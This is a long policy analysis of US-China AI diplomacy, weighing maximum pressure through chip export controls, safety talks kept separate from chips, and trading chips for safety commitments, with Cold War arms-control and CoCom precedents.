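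Both criticisms are fair, but the comparison leaves out that four months later the two governments reached a small agreement on an incident channel, which does not limit anyone's models, while most of the controls stayed in place. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms negotiation. He could reply that such a channel does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, and that the two countries will eventually need an agreement that does.

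McGuire compared his theory with the Cold War record in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, in September, on the day Xi visited the White House. Nearly every treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons came when the two sides were roughly equal, and kept them that way. The main exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had concluded that his country could not afford the arms race. McGuire finds no case of a trailing state accepting limits on a decisive technology while it still thought it could win.

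The 1987 treaty is also the best precedent for applying pressure during talks. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as the first missiles arrived, returned in March 1985 and reached agreement in 1987. So the pressure worked, but it took eight years, including almost sixteen months without talks. McGuire estimates that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months, so it would double about four times during a break of that length. The United States also agreed to scrap the missiles it had deployed in return for Soviet concessions, whereas McGuire would keep chips out of the bargaining altogether.

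### The lead as a condition for safety

McGuire is mainly concerned with what China would sign, while Anthropic adds an argument about how developers and governments behave in a close race. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), which Chinese state media attacked, argues that if Chinese models match American ones or trail them only slightly, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a lead of one or two years, an American developer could hold back a model for another month of tests without a Chinese rival overtaking it. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts and thinks it will go best while the United States has a large advantage.

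The company also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that some Chinese safeguards are weak, but they do not show that a close race is the cause. American companies would also keep racing one another even if China fell far behind.

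Anthropic has a commercial stake in the policies it recommends. It sells access to its models in competition with Chinese developers, several of which give theirs away. In the future it prefers, Chinese firms compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Its proposals include action against distillation, which would protect its own products. That is a reason to check its claims, though McGuire, who doesn't sell AI models, recommends much the same policy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is harsher. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer and suggests that so few experts have challenged the company because many of them work there or hope to.

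Bessent makes the simplest case for a lead, arguing that China is talking because it is behind. In May he told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were winning (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*).

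Nobody can test Bessent's explanation directly, because China has never been ahead. Beijing may well want to hear about abilities it does not yet have. But McGuire himself writes that China has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, so it did not need new pressure to become interested. Doubling the lead also would not necessarily double China's willingness to sign an agreement.

The administration has not really tried combining pressure with talks. News of the H200 licences broke in May while Bessent was praising the American lead. He told CNBC that he had no knowledge of them and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. It is hard to call this maximum pressure when the official in charge of the AI talks does not know which chip sales have been licensed.

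McGuire's plan has a further difficulty if it succeeds. His bargain requires the United States, by then far ahead, to accept at least modest limits on its own models. Yet Bessent told the Economic Club that China's getting ahead was the biggest risk in AI, greater than safety or job losses, and Trump came out of the September summit still determined to outpace China. The history McGuire cites includes no leading state that gave up its overall advantage by treaty. A wider lead might therefore make China more willing to bargain but the United States less willing. McGuire has suggested another way his plan might work. According to the news site Domino Theory, he told Politico that a lead would let Washington write the AI regulations it thought best and then push China to adopt them. Cai Cuihong's conditions for the talks rule out such an arrangement.

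### China's record on arms control

McGuire expects Chinese leaders to see any limit on AI as arms control, which they distrust. He reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China has a poor record of keeping the commitments it makes.

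The word "struggle" is weak evidence by itself, because the Chinese term, *douzheng*, is a stock Communist Party expression that officials also use for fighting floods and epidemics. The lesson drawn from the Soviet collapse is stronger evidence, and it is consistent with China's refusal to cap its nuclear forces. Beijing has declined to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms talks, saying that its arsenal is much smaller. By the Pentagon's estimates, that arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. In July 2024 China also suspended its arms-control consultations with Washington to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

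China has accepted other kinds of limits. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the convention banning chemical weapons in 1997, which lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. It announced a halt to nuclear testing in 1996. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to cap troops near their shared borders and allow inspections. These agreements show that China will sometimes accept outside checks on its own forces, though they do not contradict McGuire's claim that China has refused substantive arms control with the United States.

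China's compliance with its nuclear commitments has been uneven. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for machines that enrich uranium. In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in 2020, which Beijing denied.

Evan Medeiros, a political scientist who later ran Asia policy in the Obama White House, is more hopeful about the record. His *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) is a history of Chinese policy on the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles from 1980 to 2004. He finds that China moved gradually from attacking the international rules to supporting most of them, and that American diplomacy was an important cause. The United States used both penalties and rewards. In 1997, for example, China promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the Clinton administration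 then cleared the way for American companies to sell China nuclear technology.

Medeiros's history supports McGuire's belief that pressure can change Chinese policy, but is evidence against using pressure without rewards. It mostly covers China's promises not to help other countries obtain weapons. The closest AI equivalent would be a promise to keep dangerous models from terrorists, which is the kind of agreement Bessent says he wants. China's refusal to cap its warheads is better evidence of whether it would limit its own most advanced models, and on that question McGuire's pessimism seems justified.

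McGuire's other explanation is that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, and that within a year of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He slightly overstates the lack of earlier progress, since both countries had signed the 1959 treaty that keeps weapons and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica, but the crisis clearly sped things up.

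But China has had its own nuclear scare. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing during the fighting, a Chinese operator reportedly refused to put him through. That October, China's leaders left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack and put the armed forces on alert. The scare helped persuade Mao Zedong to seek better relations with the United States, but it did not lead to arms control with Moscow. McGuire is therefore wrong that Chinese leaders have nothing comparable to draw on, but the episode strengthens his case against waiting for a disaster, because a frightened government may look for an ally instead of a treaty.

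### Would China sign from a position of permanent weakness?

McGuire cites the partial test ban of 1963 as an achievement of the missile crisis, but China rejected it. In 1959 the Soviet Union, China's main supplier, had gone back on a promise to give it a sample atomic bomb, and a year later it withdrew its advisers. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban, China, which was far behind them, denounced it as a fraud that protected their nuclear monopoly. China built its own weapons, testing its first bomb in October 1964 and stopping tests only in 1996, after 45 explosions.

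*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) generally favours pressure but raises a similar worry. It argues that China will never agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington threaten "throttling" to obtain a deal that binds both countries. A threat gives a government a reason to agree only if agreeing averts it. Under McGuire's maximum-pressure plan, however, the controls would already be in force with no prospect of being lifted, so China's only reward for signing would be whatever limits the United States placed on itself.

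Defenders of the controls have a good answer to half of this objection. They would say that China can refuse to sign but cannot repeat what it did with the bomb. A country needs only a modest number of warheads to deter an attack, whereas AI developers need more and better chips every year. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that predicts Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. The controls also did not create China's ambition to make its own chips, because it was spending heavily on its chip industry years before they began.

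The Fudan researchers give a figure more favorable to Chinese chipmakers, saying they supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped within China in 2025. Both figures can be right, because the controls keep most of Nvidia's production out of China and leave local firms a larger share of a smaller market. The researchers also note that DeepSeek's V4 model can run on several Chinese chips, including Huawei's.

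How much a Chinese chip industry matters depends on when AI will transform economies and armies. Anthropic thinks the next two years or so will settle the competition, in which case Chinese factories that catch up in the 2030s will be too late to change the outcome. Ding, who studies the slow spread of electricity and other general technologies, thinks AI's effects could take a decade or more. If so, controls that speed up an independent Chinese supply would leave Washington with less influence when AI began to matter most.

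The effects of AI on cybersecurity have already come faster than those of electricity did. With access to Anthropic's Mythos model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. This supports Anthropic's estimate of the urgency, at least for hacking. It doesn't answer the other half of the objection, that a China short of chips could still refuse an agreement, as it refused the test ban treaty in 1963, before it had a nuclear bomb.

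Ding also thinks tighter controls would make it harder for governments to cooperate on built-in chip features that could one day check whether anyone is breaking an AI agreement. A country that has learned to do without American chips has little reason to trust American monitoring devices. He allows that the controls may still be worthwhile, and mainly wants their supporters to admit that they have drawbacks.

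### Does public talk of denial spoil technical exchange?

Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, complaining that Anthropic never explains how deeper safety work with China would survive "sharper competitive denial". He argues that Americans will make technical discussions of safety harder if they publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily gave his argument some support by complaining that Anthropic had urged tougher measures against China when it could have advocated dialogue.

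The best reply is that the official talks have continued despite repeated language of this kind. Bessent made his "nothing else would matter" remark in early September, and later that month the two governments agreed on the incident channel. In November he was still promising an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The rule on remote access came six days later, and Trump and Xi still plan to meet in Miami.

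The talks have not collapsed, but Triolo was writing about technical exchange. Chinese fear that an admission will become grounds for a ban matters more there than in a meeting of ministers. The promised exchange of testing methods will test Triolo's point better than the summits have.

His objection would also be easier to meet than the one about permanent inferiority, since Washington can refuse to sell a chip without accusing the buyer of theft. But people who use such language are usually addressing other Americans. Anthropic was asking Congress and the administration for tighter rules, and Bessent made his September remark at an event held by Breitbart, a conservative news site. Language that persuades those audiences to support the controls is unlikely to reassure a laboratory in Beijing.

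## The case for keeping safety talks separate from chips

American officials would have less need to reassure a laboratory in Beijing if each government worked on AI safety for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who direct the Carnegie Endowment's research on Chinese AI, think Washington can expect no more than such parallel work for now, but that this is enough to make talks worthwhile. Like McGuire, they would keep chips out of those talks, but they do not count on pressure to make China accept limits on its models.

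Sheehan (2026) describes an approach called "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country keeps advancing AI and reduces its dangers because it believes its own security requires this, whatever the other does. Governments make the most important decisions at home. Talks help developers in both countries build safer systems and show each government what precautions the other is taking. Sheehan thinks leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety work will assume the rival has dropped it to win the race.

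Sheehan argues that American officials cannot take Chinese officials' word that they test for some danger, but can often tell from a long technical conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about the problem. This seems right for testing methods, where a bluffing delegation soon runs out of detail. Such a conversation would reveal little about a secret programme, and Sheehan admits that officials who understand a danger may still fail to act on it.

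### Exchange instead of negotiation

In a negotiation, each side makes concessions in return for the other's. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each scrapped weapons on condition that the other did, and either could have stopped if the other stopped. In an exchange of methods, by contrast, an American laboratory might explain how it organises the people who try to make a model misbehave, and a Chinese laboratory might explain how it screens users. Each would then decide for itself what to do. Neither could punish the other by abandoning its own tests, because it never adopted them in return for anything.

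In their July 2026 Brookings proposal, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander would rule out any arrangement in which one country tests its models or restrains its developers only because the other agrees to do the same. Their example of acceptable cooperation is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. In their view, the two leaders negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy, since each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge.

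*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes an older case. In the early 1960s the United States unilaterally gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Preventing a rogue Soviet officer from firing a warhead made Americans safer too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

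A hypothetical example shows the limits of this reasoning. Suppose that testing a model for dangerous abilities takes resources worth 4 units and prevents 6 units of expected damage at home. A country should then test whatever its rival does. Now suppose that holding back a powerful model for six months delays its benefits, a loss of 10 units, and prevents 6 units of damage in each country. A country that holds back alone loses 4 units overall. If both hold back, each loses 10 and avoids 12, for a gain of 2, but either would gain 6 by releasing its own model while the other waited. Talks without concessions can therefore spread testing, but they will not produce the delay.

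Sheehan accepts much of this. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and thinks ones with real force are probably impossible for now. His case therefore depends on how much of the danger each country can reduce through measures worth taking even if the other does nothing.

China seems to see some of these measures as worthwhile. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institution, tested 18 models for seven kinds of extreme risk in July 2025, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his own company's, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). One reason for China's interest, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), is that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. The paper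 adds that the party probably fears a hurried American laboratory more than its own.

Both governments have also begun to restrict models without any deal. In June the US government used an export control order, addressed to one company, to keep foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models, and it later lifted the order for one of them. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards requiring its best models to stay closed, but he traces both moves partly to each government's fear that the other would use the models to attack it. Precautions that two countries take because they distrust each other may protect them better from each other than from a criminal gang or an escaped model.

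### What each side would share and hold back

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) gives the most detailed agenda for an exchange. It proposes that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers but not what they find. For example, researchers can partly test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by giving people of varying expertise a harmless but similar task in a secure laboratory. They then measure whether those with AI help finish faster or more accurately than those with only published papers. The two countries would discuss laboratory security and the choice of harmless tasks, but not how experts get around a model's refusals or how much biological knowledge makes a model unsafe.

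The same rule applies to safeguards. Filters that block harmful requests are separate from the model, so developers can compare them without revealing how they built the model. Knight and Singer would exclude any method that requires access to a model's inner workings.

Even this much carries some risk. Bucknall and colleagues, who include Singer, point out that research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance. A rival could also learn secrets from an exchange or plant a hidden flaw in jointly built software. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals are shared testing protocols and research on verification, the means of checking that the other side keeps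 an agreement. Sheehan weighs the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

The Center for American Progress goes further and would have both countries publish their latest research on controlling AI and aligning it with its users' aims. It argues that the United States could gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the American methods into open-weight models that people download worldwide. This is the clearest example of a measure that doesn't require an agreement with China. Companies would find it difficult to carry out, though, because they would have to separate the safety findings from the commercially valuable ones.

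Some Americans value the talks for less cooperative reasons. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that without dialogue Washington could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would probably send people who would say little. Bessent's public agenda is more reassuring. He said on 10 November that the talks would cover the exchange of testing methods and how to keep advanced models under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

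### Why chips and open models stay off the agenda

In a chips-for-safety bargain, the United States would ease its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer thinks this bargain should be rejected "just as it was rejected in 2024". He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry is neither realistic nor desirable. His main evidence is the failure of the Geneva talks, which he blames on the two delegations' different aims.

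Sheehan gives a better reason for keeping safety talks separate from chips. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so progress takes sustained effort by people who want to solve the problem. A government that took up safety research only to obtain chips would do the work badly. Sheehan would walk away from the talks if Chinese officials cared only about chips.

This argument is persuasive about testing, because outsiders can hardly tell a diligent test programme from a token one. It is much less persuasive about acts that anyone can observe. If China agreed not to publish a particular model's weights, others could see whether the files appeared online, and keeping the agreement would protect a hospital equally well whether China did so willingly or grudgingly.

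MacCarthy and Schonander also see a political advantage in leaving chips out of safety talks, because members of Congress who want much tighter controls can still support the talks, as McGuire does, so long as they do not threaten the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the governments discuss chips elsewhere if they wished.

They also apply the principle to Washington. If China may not use safety talks to loosen the controls, the United States may not use them to limit the abilities of Chinese models, as the controls do. In particular, American negotiators should not press China to give up open-weight models. Beijing would see that as a backdoor attempt to hold back its companies, and the request would look odd from an administration whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised the "geostrategic value" of open models.

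This addresses the strongest part of the Chinese containment argument, but it also leaves terrorists free to download the same models. MacCarthy and Schonander propose joint research on making open models harder to misuse, which they call an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the talks they propose could do little about a capable model whose weights are already public.

MacCarthy, writing alone on the same day, suggested a way around this that Beijing might like less. American law could require the websites and cloud companies that distribute AI models to check that foreign open models had passed US safety tests. The tests would apply to American models too, and a neutral body would set the standards. Cai Cuihong's conditions for the talks exclude compliance rules that the United States defines alone, so whether the proposal met them would depend largely on who chose the neutral body.

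### What thirteen experts thought was feasible

For an article that ChinaTalk published in September 2026, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel tried to find out which topics the US and Chinese governments could still discuss productively despite their bad relations. He polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from AI safety work or from "Track II" dialogues, which are meetings of unofficial experts. He found the officials through his professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals. Each person scored twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, and once for value in reducing serious risks.

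Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the highest-scoring topics were nuclear risk, non-state actors, controls on models that could assist biological attacks, and the wider danger of AI helping people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons.

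Thirteen hand-picked people cannot show what experts in general believe. With seven officials, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 would shift the group's average by almost 0.3 on a scale four points wide, enough to move a topic across the 50% line. The difference between the groups is more reliable because it runs the same way on nearly every topic, but the groups also selected themselves. Participants in unofficial dialogues presumably believe in dialogue, and the former officials had sat through many failed ones. Kimmel reports no Chinese respondents, although what is feasible depends as much on Beijing as on Washington.

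The scores also do not measure whether easing the chip controls would make any topic more feasible. Kimmel's history of failed talks is more helpful on that question. He lists the crises that led China to break off contacts: NATO's bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter, and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. None concerned technology controls. That supports the view that safety talks can survive the controls, though it means that leaving chips off the agenda would not protect the talks from a crisis over Taiwan.

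### The Cold War embargo and the arms treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union made arms control agreements for decades while the United States restricted Soviet access to technology. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and eventually Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. During the embargo, Washington and Moscow signed the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972 and the missile treaty of 1987.

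However, the controls were tighter in some periods than in others. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for the chip controls, finds that members kept to a narrow embargo that worked reasonably well in the 1960s. During the détente of the 1970s, they granted themselves thousands of exceptions a year, and State Department officials at times favoured easing controls to encourage the Soviet Union to accept arms limits. Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*, by Brendan Thomas-Noone, adds that the United States and the Soviet Union signed 11 agreements on scientific and technical cooperation between 1972 and 1974, which led to 250 working groups.

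The 1972 limits are a poor example of arms control without technology concessions, because Washington was offering such concessions at the same time. The treaties of 1963 and 1968 are better examples. The 1987 treaty is too, with some qualification, since the United States had pressed its allies to tighten the embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. These three treaties show that rivals can sign important agreements without relaxing an embargo, though they do not show that relaxing one never helps.

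Détente also showed the danger of using technology as a reward. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. But Thomas-Noone finds that the scientific contacts gave the two sides enough shared technical knowledge to help them conclude arms agreements. Singer and Sheehan hope for a similar benefit from an exchange of testing methods.

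The CoCom period is a good precedent for agreements that limit neither country's main programme. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two superpowers kept their arsenals and worked to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists would follow a similar logic. The 1963 hotline did not require either side to give up weapons, just as the 2026 incident channel does not require either side to give up chips.

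The comparison does not hold for a limit on AI models. By 1963 the Soviet Union had its own uranium, plutonium, warhead designs and rockets, and in 1961 it had set off the largest bomb ever tested. The embargo could deny it better computers and machine tools, but not the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon. The test ban therefore restricted an activity that the embargo barely affected, and it restricted both countries equally. Chips, by contrast, are the main input to a frontier model. If China accepted a limit on its models, it would be accepting a shared restriction on top of one that the United States already imposes on China alone.

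China would also gain more from relief than the Soviet Union could have. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mostly to an economy that could not put foreign technology to use, whereas Chinese firms absorb it and improve on it. China could turn extra chips into better models within months, so it has more reason to keep bringing up relief.

Some Chinese experts draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American visitor to Beijing recalls mentioning to a Chinese counterpart how the two superpowers had built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The visitor also writes that everyone he met complained first about export controls, then about remote access and blacklists, and only afterwards asked to talk about managing risk.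 This is one traveller's account, but it suggests that Chinese experts raise chips first and also want to discuss other things.

### Who gains from leaving chips out

Leaving chips out of the talks suits Washington because the chip controls stay in place. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* argues that the United States is unlikely to persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while it runs a separate effort to stop the spread of AI technology to China. Kimmel reports the opposite worry among American critics, who think long talks suit China because its companies can keep copying American models and releasing their own in the meantime. Both suspicions can be correct, because each government wants to keep part of the present situation.

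MacCarthy and Schonander make the fairest proposal because they would keep each side's main demand out of the talks, China's for chips and the United States' for an end to Chinese open models. The Carnegie proposals are less balanced because Sheehan and Singer explicitly rule out relief from the controls but give China no comparable assurance about its models.

China can also bargain over chips in trade talks, where it has more to offer. Trump let sales of H20 chips and chip design software resume in the summer of 2025, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. American factories need those minerals and Washington can measure the shipments, so access to them is a stronger offer than a promise to test AI models carefully would be.

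In practice the two sets of talks are hardly separate. Bessent's meetings with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September covered AI, trade and rare earths, as Curi and Caputo (2026) had reported beforehand in *Scoop*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of the economic and trade consultations. Although the American side kept chips out of the AI talks, the officials who discussed rogue models were also discussing minerals and tariffs. Kimmel would leave export controls to "economic channels", but AI safety is now discussed in those channels too. That gives China a chance to raise chips in the next session, and it makes it harder to arrange the conversation Knight and Singer want, one insulated from the ups and downs of the relationship.

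The case for separation holds as long as Washington asks China only for things it would do anyway. It would fail if Washington asked Beijing to delay a frontier model or withhold its weights, because China would make the sacrifice and other countries would get much of the benefit. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off such requests until a gradual exchange had restored some trust. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Neither proposal specifies what the United States should offer at that point.

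## The case for trading chips for safety commitments

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would offer to loosen the chip controls. He supported them in January 2023, when he wrote in the Washington Post that they would plausibly keep China from frontier AI and give the United States a big lead. He explained why he had changed his mind in an interview with The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), published a few days before Trump's visit to Beijing.

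By then, Mallaby said, Chinese developers were only about six months behind, so the controls had slowed them a little without stopping them from building powerful AI. He also thinks the controls did diplomatic damage. They deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and the help of Americans who know how to use them, and he says it is hard for those on the receiving end not to see "an act of aggression". The danger he considers most likely is criminals and terrorists using powerful AI, and Washington cannot deal with it alone because Chinese laboratories publish models that anyone can download. If Beijing wanted looser controls in return for an agreement on this, he thinks that "would be a trade worth considering". He would begin talks while the controls were still in force and would not drop them unilaterally.

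Part of his confidence comes from an eight-day book tour of China in 2026, when he had about 30 conversations about AI with researchers and companies such as Huawei. People kept bringing up safety without prompting, although friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. He admits this is thin evidence about the Chinese government. His Chinese translator warned him that the elite discusses safety, but that the Communist Party has little will to do anything except accelerate.

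China might offer safety commitments in exchange for chips even if the controls hardly slow it, because a trade requires only that China value the chips more than the United States values withholding them. Mallaby says the controls deeply disrupted some of China's most important companies, so they may do considerable harm to Chinese industry while adding little to American security. McGuire, his colleague at the Council, disputes that the security benefit is small. He expects the chip shortage to hurt Chinese developers more each year as models need more compute. If he is right, Washington would be giving up something far more valuable than Mallaby thinks.

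Most critics of the controls do not propose trading chips for safety commitments. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent about two decades working in China, says in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the controls backfired. He recalls that the day after new restrictions, officials were phoning Chinese chip firms to offer money and customers. He wants the two governments to warn each other of attacks, share the software flaws they find and stop laboratory machines from making dangerous viruses, but he does not suggest offering chips in return. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* made a commercial case for loosening the controls, but it rested on the premise that AI progress had levelled off, which the models of 2026 have disproved.

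### Easing the controls in return for specified measures

Under Mallaby's proposed bargain, Washington would remove or loosen the controls. Both governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would let developers publish the weights of the most dangerous models. He expects other countries to follow, because none of them has its own complete supply of chips, data centres and models.

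Mallaby debated the idea with McGuire on the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He bases it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries have civilian nuclear power if they did not build weapons. Countries would likewise get AI if they kept powerful models closed. McGuire pointed out that China took 24 years to join that treaty. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, has told Mallaby that an AI treaty would struggle to define what it forbids, because a warhead is easy to recognise but one AI model can do both harmless and harmful work.

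The review would be a small concession for Beijing. Graylin estimates that China's internet regulator has already checked 700 or 800 models before release, for political messages as well as safety. Giving up open weights would be a much larger concession, because Chinese developers short of compute rely on them to reach foreign customers. With more chips, the developers could keep the weights private and sell access from their own data centres. This seems the best reason for Washington to offer chips rather than something else.

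Advocates of easing chip controls disagree on what to ask for in return. Paul Triolo, who doubts that technical talks can survive tighter controls, proposed in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the two governments discuss confidence-building measures, such as looser controls on chips for inference, the running of models after training. He would also have the whole industry publish its model weights, because he thinks secrecy makes the race more dangerous, so he and Mallaby would ask China for opposite things.

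Triolo was writing in 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of the H20, an inference chip. Washington has since loosened its controls further than he asked, in return for a share of the revenue rather than safety commitments. Fortune (2025) described this exchange for the H20, and FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) described it for the more powerful chips that followed. The main things Washington still has to trade are Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the machines that make advanced chips. But David Feith, a former official on Trump's National Security Council, told Congress in June 2026 that the administration's policy was still to keep Blackwell chips out of China.

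The administration could ease the rules on chips by regulation, without a vote in Congress, as the Commerce Department did for the H200. Congress could overrule it by statute, and many lawmakers want to tighten the rules instead. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines would also need the consent of the Dutch government, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Chinese regulators who have discouraged purchases of the H200 would have to let the chips in.

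Nobody in the Chinese government appears to have said publicly which safety measures China would adopt in return for chips. *MAD problem*, a 2026 article on the AI rivalry, reports the closest thing to an offer. It cites people familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks, who said that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. That would have been a condition for talking, with no promise of safety measures to follow. If Beijing did set this condition, it has since dropped it, because China joined the 2026 talks with most of the controls still in force.

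### Access for countries that accept safety rules

Washington could offer chips and cloud computing to every country that adopts common safety rules, instead of negotiating an exchange with China alone. The best-known plan of this kind is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by a legal scholar who used to work at OpenAI. Its name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology.

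Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers to a shared standard, spread the benefits of AI to poorer members, and together keep advanced chips, cloud computing and high-risk models from countries outside the group. Each government would enforce the standard at home, and international experts and other members would check its work. A government that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

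A poorer country would get a substantial offer, perhaps including subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, and cash, but China would get no definite offer. The core members would be the United States and its democratic allies, because they control the supply of chips. They would probably shut China out at first, though O'Keefe leaves open whether autocracies could join. One of his reasons for admitting China is that it may build its own chip industry, after which the group could not control the supply without it. China would then be most welcome at about the time it stopped needing the group's chips, so a Chinese leader who accepted this reasoning would build more chip factories before applying.

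The Biden administration's global rule of January 2025, since abandoned, is the closest the United States has come to such a system. The rule left close allies almost unrestricted, but it put China in the tier for countries under American arms embargoes, and China could not have left that tier by adopting safety rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The 2025 South China Morning Post opinion article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty with China as a founding party. Trump and Xi would sign it, and it would restrict AI development only when models come close to posing a global threat. A network of AI safety institutes, with China as a member, would judge when models reach that point. Governments would enforce the treaty by regulating compute on equal terms, which would replace the American controls. Washington would give up its power to decide alone who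 gets chips, while Beijing would give foreign experts a say over Chinese models and would presumably have to open its data centres to some kind of monitoring.

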